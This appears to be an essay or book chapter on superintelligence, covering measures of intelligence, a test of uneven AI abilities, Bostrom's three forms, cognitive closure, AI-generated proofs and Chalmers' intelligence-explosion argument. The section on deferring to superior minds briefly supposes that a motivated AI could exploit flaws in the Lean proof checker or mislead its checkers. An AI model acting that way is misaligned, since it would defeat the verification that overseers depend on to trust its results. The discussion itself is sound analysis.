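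Even when one mind is clearly superior to another, nobody can conclude that it is ten times as intelligent. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) quotes at length the Czech scientist Ivan Havel, who imagined a space with one axis for every conceivable ability. Some axes would have a proper scale, some would allow only "better" and "worse", and some would record only whether a mind has the ability. For example, a tester can count the digits someone remembers, but can perhaps only rank people by tact.

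A ranking of minds by intelligence doesn't show how large the gaps between them are. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same ranking as scores of 3,000, 2 and 1. Chess ratings do measure gaps. Under the standard formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the available points, wherever the two are on the scale. But the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, but it would reduce the ratio between ratings of 2,800 and 1,400 from 2 to about 1.6. So a player rated 2,800 isn't "twice as good" as one rated 1,400 in any meaningful sense. "Ten times as intelligent" needs a scale with both a fixed unit and a meaningful zero. The Legg–Hutter score has such a zero, but its ratios change with the reference machine.

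### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test that gives some evidence of how uneven current machines' abilities are. They wanted questions that people find easy but that a leading AI model sometimes gets wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

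To build the test, the researchers wrote questions and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They added close variants of each, with different names or layouts but the same logic. Four people then answered each original question with only pen and paper, and the researchers kept only the questions that at least three of them got right. After further checks, they had 136 families of four questions, or 544 in total. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, without letting the models use tools.

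On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues were more interested in whether a model could be right every time. For each family of four questions, they calculated the chance that a model would answer every question correctly in all four tries, or 16 correct answers in a row. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did this for 92.4% of families. The top five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

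Small error rates grow quickly under this rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have gotten 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did much better than that because it failed a few questions repeatedly and almost never missed the rest.

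The models tended to do worst on the kinds of questions that people did best on. On the larger set of draft questions, people scored lowest on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 76%, and highest on vision, at 84%. On the questions that survived, the models averaged 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 83% on vision. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from mistakes in reading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way something pointed. Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64.

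This is good evidence that models' abilities are uneven, with models far above people at some tasks and below them at others. It is weaker evidence that people are more reliable. Individual people got 90.8% of the final original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had removed questions that people found hard and kept ones that models had failed. Nobody asked the human volunteers the same questions repeatedly. If their errors were random, they would answer a question correctly 16 times in a row about 21% of the time, although people probably repeat particular mistakes too.

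The results also don't show how often models make silly mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for questions that would cause them. A silly mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such failures with optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody takes as a sign that people are stupid.

Uneven abilities complicate the idea that AI will first reach human level and later become superhuman. If a machine counts as an AGI only once it matches a typical person at almost every task, it won't qualify until its weakest skills reach that level. By then it may already be far better than people at most other things. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. The gap between AGI and superintelligence could therefore be narrower than the terms suggest.

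### Counting people instead of points

Without a unit of intelligence, we can still gauge how far a machine exceeds humans by asking how many people it would take to match it. Genewein and colleagues set their threshold for superintelligence this way. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such a group on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

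If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the human group puts in 300,000 person-years of expert work, and the machine has to beat the result within about a year. This standard is much higher than Bostrom's. A machine that easily beat the best living person in every field would be a superintelligence by his definition, but it might still lose to 30,000 engineers at designing an airliner.

A standard based on "what humans can do" keeps rising, because people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that if people may use any technology they can invent, they could always match a superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the task. Fixing the technology at 2010 and the time at ten years rules this out. But nobody can run the comparison, because no one can gather 30,000 experts who have forgotten everything since 2010. In practice,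 someone would have to guess what such a group could have done.

They also consider a test they call "human obsolescence", which a machine would pass if it performed about as well alone as it did working with a large group of people. This test has the advantage of needing no fixed date, because the people may use the latest tools, including the machine itself. As a small example, a chess grandmaster who teams up with Stockfish today adds little, if anything, to its play.

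Genewein and colleagues think this second bar could be considerably higher than the first, because people working with a very capable AI may still contribute something long after it has surpassed them. They also warn against reading too much into the name, because even if people could contribute no useful thinking, someone would still have to decide which results are worth having. They therefore keep the first definition. One practical merit of the second is that researchers can test it on particular tasks by comparing a machine's results with and without human help.

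### Speed

Bostrom's first form is speed superintelligence, a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. The arithmetic is simple:

| Speed-up | Time on the clock for one year of thought | Thought in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 37 days | 3.3 days |
| 10,000 times | 53 minutes | 9 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 32 seconds | 913 years |

At 10,000 times human speed, Bostrom says, a mind could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem almost frozen to it. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which then drifts toward the carpet for several hours while the fast mind reads some scientific papers and takes a nap. (He is being a little generous. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter.)

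A mind that ran a million times faster than a human's would spend much of its time waiting. A message sent at the speed of light to the far side of the Earth and back would take about a day and a half of the mind's own time. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 guide to Bostrom's book for an online reading group, notes his suggestion that a fast mind might cope with these delays by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

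The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) doubts that speed itself has much to do with intelligence. He argues that a mind needs an efficient way of storing and finding what it knows in order to recognise patterns, and that engineers can always get more raw speed by running more processors in parallel. Vinge made a similar point in his 1993 paper by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He suggested that a thousand years of the dog's thoughts would probably not add up to one human insight.

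Vinge's example is convincing about dogs, but a human mind would gain more from extra time to think. People eventually solve many problems that they can't solve in an hour, and they can write down what they find and build on it. A physicist with 900 years to think between breakfast and dinner would surely produce things that no ordinary physicist could. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so this physicist would count as superintelligent.

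### Numbers

The second form is collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller minds whose combined performance across many general fields vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Adding members or organising them better can improve it.

The clearest recent example of many AI systems working on one problem is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether these equations can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

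If all the agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours in less than four days, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year 440 years. The 30,000 experts in the example above would put in nearly 700 times as many hours. The comparison is loose, since an hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of an expert's.

There is also a dispute about how much of the idea came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the run is better evidence that large numbers of agents can carry a method through than that they can invent one.

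A hundred years of work by 10,000 agents is also not the same as one agent working for a hundred years. Some steps have to wait for others. Computer scientists describe the effect with Amdahl's law: if a fraction p of a job can be split among N workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

If a job is 95% divisible, 10,000 workers can do it just under 20 times as fast as one worker, and if it is 99.9% divisible, about 909 times as fast. The indivisible part soon takes up nearly all the time, so hiring more workers barely helps. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who thought and typed ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only slightly sooner than one.

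This suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable crowd can, at least as well. The guide raises one exception, since a crowd may include people with different knowledge and approaches, but adds that a single fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

Human science gives some reason to doubt that adding more minds produces proportionally more discoveries. In the discussion below the guide, one participant used four lists of important advances to estimate that significant discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each publishable experiment had been much harder than the last. The estimate is shaky because people who compile lists of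 great discoveries tend to choose a similar number for each period, so the number per scientist would fall as science grew even if scientists were as productive as ever.

### What digital minds can do that brains cannot

Digital minds could be faster than human ones because of their hardware, and more numerous because a program is a file that can be copied. Artificial neurons could be faster than biological ones, and Bostrom points out in his 2014 book that signals also travel between electronic components about two million times faster than they do along nerves. A computer can also be as large as a warehouse, since it doesn't have to fit inside a skull.

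The ability to copy a mind may matter even more. If it takes ten years to train a surgeon, training 10,000 surgeons takes 100,000 years of study. A company that had trained one digital surgeon could make the other 9,999 by copying a file, memories included. It could also pause, store and restart the copies as needed. Each copy would begin with the same goals, so a group of them might avoid some of the quarrels that slow down human organisations.

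Genewein and colleagues add that copies can pool what they learn. When identical systems train on different experiences, their makers can average the resulting adjustments and apply them to every copy. If a thousand copies each spent a day on a different task, every copy could end the day having learned something from all thousand tasks. People have to put their experience into words first, which loses most of it. Pooling is still limited, because watching a recording of someone else's decisions doesn't always teach a learner what would have happened if it had acted differently.

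People can communicate only a little of what they think, and this limit might even be an advantage. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, general ideas partly because of it. A machine that could transmit everything might never need to summarise, and so might never learn to. They reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether this is enough.

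Copies also share their mistakes. Ten thousand copies of one surgeon would all have the same gap in their training. Even separately built systems can share gaps. On one family of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models from three companies failed the same variant, though the models had little trouble with the other three. Polling more models and taking a vote would not have helped much there.

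### Does quality reduce to speed and numbers?

Bostrom's third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent in some other way. He compares it to the gap between humans and other animals, which doesn't come from human brains being faster or more numerous. He also compares it to the gap between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it, which extra time doesn't close. A quality superintelligence would have abilities that all humans lack in practice, and it might have thoughts that no human could follow. *Superintelligence 5* notes that nobody knows what multiplying this kind of intelligence by ten would mean.

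According to a well-known argument, the quality of a mind is nothing beyond its speed and memory. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. A patient person with a pencil can also imitate a computer by carrying out its instructions one at a time. So if a superintelligence is a program, a human could in principle produce all of its answers.

Kevin Kelly rightly objects that this ignores time. If a program needs a trillion steps of arithmetic to produce one word, a person doing one step a second would take about 32,000 years to produce it. Even at a million times human speed, each word would take more than eleven days. The person would also have to get the program from somewhere, and would not need to understand any of the result. It seems more natural to say that the program has the ability and the person serves as its hardware.

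*Humanity's First Exam* offers indirect evidence on this question. Kelly and colleagues varied how long models could think before answering, which is roughly equivalent to varying their speed in a fixed time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote about 230 times as much private reasoning on its longer setting as on its shorter one. Its score for whole families of questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision, perhaps because more reasoning doesn't help a model that has misread the picture.

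GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly in one try and 97.9% in at least one of four tries, so when it got a question wrong, it almost always got it wrong on every try. Weaker models gained more from extra tries. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna rose from 74.8% to 85.4%, so many of its failures were occasional mistakes rather than missing abilities.

Extra tries are useful only if someone can pick out the right one. In mathematics a proof checker can do this, so if 10,000 agents attempt a proof, only one needs to succeed. Nobody has a checker for good advice to a grieving friend or for sound foreign policy. A user given a thousand mediocre suggestions there still has to judge them, and judging well takes much of the same ability as producing a good one.

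Bostrom allows that the three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", meaning that each is best at different tasks, but he says they have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. A million fast but ordinary minds might not be able to think like a quality superintelligence, but they could spend thousands of years of their own time working out how to make one. Weaker minds have already built stronger ones in narrow fields. For example, none of Stockfish's programmers can beat it at chess. But chess has winners and losers, so they could tell whether each new version was better than the last. Builders who wanted a mind wiser than themselves would find it much harder to tell whether they were making progress.

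## Could such a mind have thoughts that no human could follow?

Bostrom suggests that a quality superintelligence might have thoughts that no human could follow, but philosophers disagree about whether there are any such thoughts. Colin McGinn argues that the human mind, like a dog's, is built so that it cannot grasp some truths. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and memory. Deutsch may be right about a person whose brain could grow without limit, but his argument applies much less to people with ordinary brains and lifespans. A mind far beyond ours could very probably have thoughts that they could not follow.

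### Cognitive closure

A dog can learn that the rattle of a lead means a walk, but no amount of training will teach it long division. McGinn calls this *cognitive closure* in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*. A mind is cognitively closed to a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and people can grasp things that a monkey can't. Minds are products of biology, as bodies are, so McGinn sees no reason to expect the human mind to be able to grasp everything.

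He compares closure to the limits of the senses. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but it is as real as the light we do see. In the same way, a theory could be true and quite ordinary even if no human could understand it.

McGinn also imagines a creature whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds worked. The creature could watch water boil and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom. It would never understand physics, and it might easily mistake its own limits for a mystery in nature.

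McGinn thinks humans can't understand how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain it, but looking inward reveals only the experience. He also argues that a full theory of how brains produce experience, applied to a bat's brain, would let people understand what echolocation is like for the bat. He thinks people can't form the concept of a kind of experience they can't have, so the full theory must be out of their reach. This argument is doubtful because a theory might explain which brain states produce which bat experiences without giving its reader any idea of how they feel.

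Demircioğlu, in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, accepts that the problem of consciousness could have a natural solution that people are unable to find, but argues that McGinn's reasons for thinking people can't find it conflict with his claim that it exists. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, considers cognitive closure more an intuition than an argument, and thinks it fits badly with intellectual history. Some of McGinn's own examples support that complaint. John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong. McGinn also says it would sound silly to claim that Cro-Magnons could know everything. But Cro-Magnons had brains much like ours. They lacked the knowledge people have built up over the roughly 40,000 years since, but a Cro-Magnon baby raised today could presumably learn physics.

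McGinn could be wrong about consciousness and still be right that there are theories humans can't grasp. A superintelligence that could grasp even one of them would have thoughts we can't follow.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, reproduces the passage. Deutsch set out the argument more fully in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch*. It has four steps:

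1. The brain is a universal computer. It can run any program that any other computer can run, and only its speed and memory limit it.
2. People can add speed and memory, at first with pencil and paper and eventually with hardware joined to the brain.
3. Another mind might have a special circuit for some kind of insight. But the circuit would only be computing something, so a device attached to a human brain could compute the same thing.
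4. If a theory were still out of reach after all this, part of the world would be inexplicable, and believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural.

Deutsch concludes that people are "universal explainers", and that an AI capable of real thought would be one too, able to explain the same range of things. According to the interview series Conversations with Tyler, he thinks the universe is comprehensible but that nobody can ever understand it fully.

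The first step is roughly right about computing, but a person who imitates a computer with a pencil needn't understand the result. One participant in the online discussion replies to this objection that Deutsch distinguishes computing from explaining. If so, the claim that brains are universal explainers needs its own defence, because it doesn't follow from their being universal computers.

The second and third steps allow changes so large that it becomes unclear who is doing the understanding. Deutsch told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect. If so, apes can understand quantum theory only in the sense that an altered ape would, and people can understand whatever a superintelligence can in much the same sense.

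Deutsch would answer that people already have the explaining program and apes don't. The best evidence for this is how far human thought has reached. People discovered quantum theory, for example, even though evolution did not prepare them for it. But this can't show that the program has no gaps, because nobody can list the ideas that people are unable to have.

In the fourth step, Deutsch treats "no human can explain it" as if it meant "nothing explains it". McGinn answers this well by pointing out that electrons aren't supernatural even though monkeys can't grasp them.

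More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, meaning they struggle with tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether these adults could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they could learn it, because the obstacles are knowledge, culture and interest. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that brains differ too. Deutsch replied that the cause could be something about how adults treat children that nobody has thought to measure.

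Even if Deutsch is right about all of them, "could" allows for a different upbringing, different wishes and any number of years. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 80 years would read about 7 billion words. If the shortest explanation of something were longer than that, no unaided individual could follow it, even if every concept in it were simple.

Deutsch might say that anything so long isn't an explanation, since good explanations are compact. But some truths may not have a compact explanation. Computers have worked out chess endgames with seven pieces, and in a few of them the winning side needs more than 500 perfect moves to force checkmate. Strong players can't say why many of these moves work. The only reason may be that every alternative fails, in which case a superintelligence wouldn't have a deeper explanation either. It might just be able to keep far more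 of the alternatives in mind at once.

### Checking, following, grasping and finding

"Following" a thought can mean several things. Take the fact that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A person can be related to it in four ways:

- **Checking the result** means having good grounds to believe it, perhaps because a reliable program has verified a proof.
- **Following each step** means seeing, for example, that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², so that if the pattern holds for one number it holds for the next.
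- **Grasping why it holds** means seeing that each odd number of tiles fits around two sides of a square and makes the next larger square.
- **Being able to find it** means thinking of the tiles without help.

An idea can be far harder to find than to understand. In 2019 Hao Huang proved the Sensitivity Conjecture, a problem about yes-or-no functions that computer scientists had failed to solve for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, guessed that the proof was hundreds of thousands or even millions of times harder to find than to understand completely. So even if no human could have come up with a superintelligence's idea, that is weak evidence that no human could follow it.

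The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, draw a related distinction between a logical proof, which a machine can check, and an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use. A proof used to be both, because no mathematician could write an enormously complicated proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible.

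The Jacobian conjecture is a case in which people soon had both. It concerns functions that use polynomial formulas to turn several complex numbers into the same number of others. Suppose such a function is reversible close up, meaning that different inputs that are close enough together never give the same output. The conjecture was that it must then be reversible everywhere. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) note that he credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample, which they verified independently with a proof assistant.

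Part of the check is simple arithmetic. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can recover the input from that output. For example, one of the function's three formulas is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which for the second input gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The rest is calculating the Jacobian determinant, which equals −2 everywhere and so guarantees that the function is reversible near any given point.

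Even after this check, the result looks like a miracle. For a function of this kind, the determinant could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and every one of them cancels. The mathematician Terence Tao tried to make this less miraculous in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which he posted on his blog What's new a day after the announcement.

Tao's version starts with multiplying polynomials. Multiplying x − 1, x − 2 or x − 3 by the product of the other two gives (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), so the result alone doesn't reveal which pair it came from. But a small change to the pair moves the roots only slightly, so someone who already knows roughly what the pair was can work it out exactly. If the two factors have no root in common and a rule fixes how they are scaled, multiplication is therefore reversible near any given pair, but not across all pairs at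 once.

The remaining difficulty is to cut the collection of pairs down to a smaller collection that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space (with complex coordinates). Tao showed by calculation that one choice works. He had followed every step and understood most of the reasons, but said he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why it works.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, took longer to understand. It concerns polynomials that take a string of bits and give a number between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if the output varies substantially across inputs, at least one bit must influence it by some minimum amount, which depends on the polynomial's degree but not on the number of bits. This matters for quantum computing because the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading its data T times is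 a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, then the most influential of the rest, and stop once the unread bits hardly affected the answer. So on yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer usually can't manage with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture that its AI system had found on its third day of work. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because the proof checker Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of them had already written an exposition. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), these four had previously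 proved a special case, so they already knew many of the relevant ideas.

Other proofs are much further from human understanding. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called part of its construction "alien craziness".

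The largest case is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. In November, Alpöge released a proof made with Claude, as *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2026) describes. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at ten seconds a line, for 2,000 hours a year, would take 24 years. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore 2026) reports that a version in ordinary mathematical prose runs to about 60,000 pages. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof within a day. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that people don't yet know why the theorem is true.

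None of this does much to weaken McGinn's or Deutsch's position, since McGinn never claimed that people can't grasp facts about polynomials, nor Deutsch that they would understand a new proof within a month. In Nautilus's *Science After Super Intelligence*, Kempes and Krakauer (2026) compare a superintelligence to an alien visitor whose knowledge people might need generations to learn.

The two proofs that people have digested are also weak evidence about far stronger minds, because the AI systems behind them had learned mathematics from human writing and were answering questions that people had asked. Every step in a Lean proof also follows rules that people designed, so the whole proof may be too long or badly organised for a reader to follow, but each step can be understood. A much stronger mind might work with concepts that have no human precedent, in fields where nobody can break its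 reasoning into small steps. The mathematics does show that even today's AI systems can produce results faster than people can understand them.

### Predicting a better player

Vinge argued in 1993 that people can't forecast what happens once minds greater than theirs are shaping events. Chess helps to show how much of this is right. If an amateur could always predict Stockfish's next move, she could play as well as Stockfish by making the moves she predicted. So a weaker player can't reliably predict a stronger one's moves. (Novelists have the same trouble when they write about characters cleverer than themselves.)

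The amateur can still predict the result. She doesn't know how Stockfish will win, but she knows that it plays to win and is very good at it. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should take about 99% of the available points. If Stockfish gives away its queen, she should suspect that she has missed something before she suspects a blunder.

To predict the outcome, then, she needs to know what the stronger mind is aiming for and whether that is achievable. Both are clear in chess. Someone facing a superintelligence with unknown goals could expect it to be effective without knowing what it would bring about. Even if its goals were known, they might be impossible to achieve, just as no amount of skill wins a lost chess position.

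### Recognising a superior mind, and deferring to it

People can recognise a mind as far superior by its results on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. They can't do so by understanding its best thoughts, since they may not be able to follow them. For example, someone who loses to the chess program Stockfish doesn't need to understand its moves to know that they have lost.

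Tao points out in *Math 2.0* (2026), a set of lecture slides, that mathematical proofs are unusual in being objectively verifiable. By contrast, the results of advice about foreign policy may take decades to appear, and luck affects them. How convincing the advice sounds is a poor guide to its quality, because a mind that is very good at arguing could make a convincing case for either side. One rough test is to ask it to argue the opposite. If that argument is just as persuasive, neither should count for much.

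When a superior mind's record is good, the case for deferring to it can be strong. Suppose a person is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions of some kind and a machine is right on 95%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right. The chance that it is the machine is

(0.95 × 0.4) ÷ (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6) ≈ 0.93

so the person should usually accept the machine's answer, even without understanding it. This calculation assumes that the new question resembles the old ones, and that the machine is not trying to mislead anyone. A record on easy-to-check questions may be no guide to hard-to-check ones, especially if the machine can tell which are which.

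Aaronson's deference in believing the proof of his own conjecture was reasonable, because he had a mechanical check and the judgement of people who understood the argument. A far stronger mind might make both less reliable, and a check is useful only if the mind being checked can't beat it. Aaronson notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has yet needed to be retracted, while several without one have. But Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit its remaining flaws to prove something false.

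Someone also has to check that the machine has answered the right question. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes four questions that Buzzard had posed about any such proof. Three concern the code and the checker. The fourth is whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, and answering it takes a person who understands both. The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, thinks that people in general can't work out what they need to ask when they lack the relevant understanding.

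The computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, imagines an AI system that designs a one-terawatt fusion power plant on principles no human had thought of. The system might also prove that the plant is safe, but a proof applies only to a mathematical model of the plant, and someone has to judge whether the model matches the real plant. Sahai wants communities of people to understand why the design works before anyone builds it. He takes seriously the reply that AI systems should make that judgement too, but objects that enormous decisions would then rest on reasons that no human community understands.

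People already rely on things they don't understand, such as aircraft, but they know that some engineers understand them and that similar aircraft have flown safely for decades. Sahai's plant would have no such history. Its owners could gather some evidence by testing parts of it and, if the design allowed, running a much smaller version first. If the design didn't allow a smaller version, a better record on other problems would be a weak reason to switch on the full-sized plant.

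## Is there a ceiling on intelligence, and what would stay out of reach?

The human level is very probably not a ceiling on intelligence. Human brains evolved under tight limits on size and energy, and machines already outperform people in several fields. Whether machines designing better machines would quickly leave people behind is much less certain, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Even a superintelligence could not, for example, send a signal faster than light or predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year. But the known limits rule out few of the feats that people hope for or fear from such a mind. What it could do would also depend on its access to money, equipment and human help.

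### Why the human level is probably not the top

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. It makes up about 2% of the body's weight but already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a larger head would make childbirth more dangerous. A computer has neither problem and can draw as much power as a city.

Evolution also had to reach the human brain through small changes, each of which left an animal that could survive and breed. In *The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk that mostly attacks the idea of superintelligence, the web developer Maciej Ceglowski accepts that there may be better minds that evolution could not reach. A motorcycle can outrun a cheetah, though someone who had only ever seen animals might not think anything could. No series of small changes leads from a cheetah to a motorcycle, so evolution first had to produce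 people, who then built one.

Bostrom adds in his 2014 book that humans were the first species on Earth to build a technological civilisation. If intelligence rose gradually among our ancestors, they probably started building one soon after they became clever enough. Humans are therefore more likely to be near the minimum intelligence that science requires than near the maximum that physics allows.

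Machines have already passed the human level in chess and in predicting the shapes of proteins, and they have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together. A single system might level off because of what they call the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mainly from what people have written, so they adopt human concepts and may be unable to form really new ones. Genewein and colleagues find it highly improbable that a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it, would reason its way to general relativity.

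If they are right, the barrier limits one way of training machines. It can't be a limit on minds in general, because people did get from there to general relativity. But that took more than two centuries and many experiments, and a machine might need experiments too.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

The best-known route past the human level is the *intelligence explosion* that Good described in 1965, in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines at a growing pace. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument as a series of premises, so that critics would have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He argues that,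 absent defeaters:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war, a legal ban or a lack of interest.

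For the first premise, Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The second premise depends on their method, because some ways of making a human-level mind can't be improved to make a more intelligent one. Parents make human-level minds, for instance, but getting better at conceiving wouldn't make their children more intelligent. A perfect electronic copy of a brain would be only as intelligent as the original, though it might run faster. But engineers can usually improve a program or a training method, so Chalmers expects AI+ to follow.

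The third premise depends on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that any gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 50 steps, intelligence would be about 117 times greater.

This seems to require a single scale of intelligence, which may not exist. Chalmers therefore gives a second version that requires only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others people care about. The link might be weak, so a machine's programming could improve enormously while its diplomacy stayed poor. Chalmers replies that a superb programmer might still create a superb diplomat. That is plausible where builders can measure success, but in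 diplomacy they often can't. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of good tests for superhuman work the "evaluation problem", and think it could stall self-improvement.

### When growth takes off and when it fizzles out

Chalmers accepts that the proportionality thesis might fail. The table shows how much depends on whether the gains are sustained. "Ability" starts at 1 and has to be something countable, such as the amount of research a system finishes in a day.

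| Generation | Every gain is 50% | Gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on | Gains halve: 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 58 | 6 | 2.38 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 11 | 2.38 |

Steady gains of 50% multiply ability by about 58 in ten generations. If the first gain is 50% and each later gain is half the one before, ability never exceeds about 2.4 times its starting level. Chalmers mentions gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which would raise ability by only about 21% in total. But shrinking gains don't always impose a ceiling. In the third column, they shrink at every step, and ability still grows without limit, though slowly.

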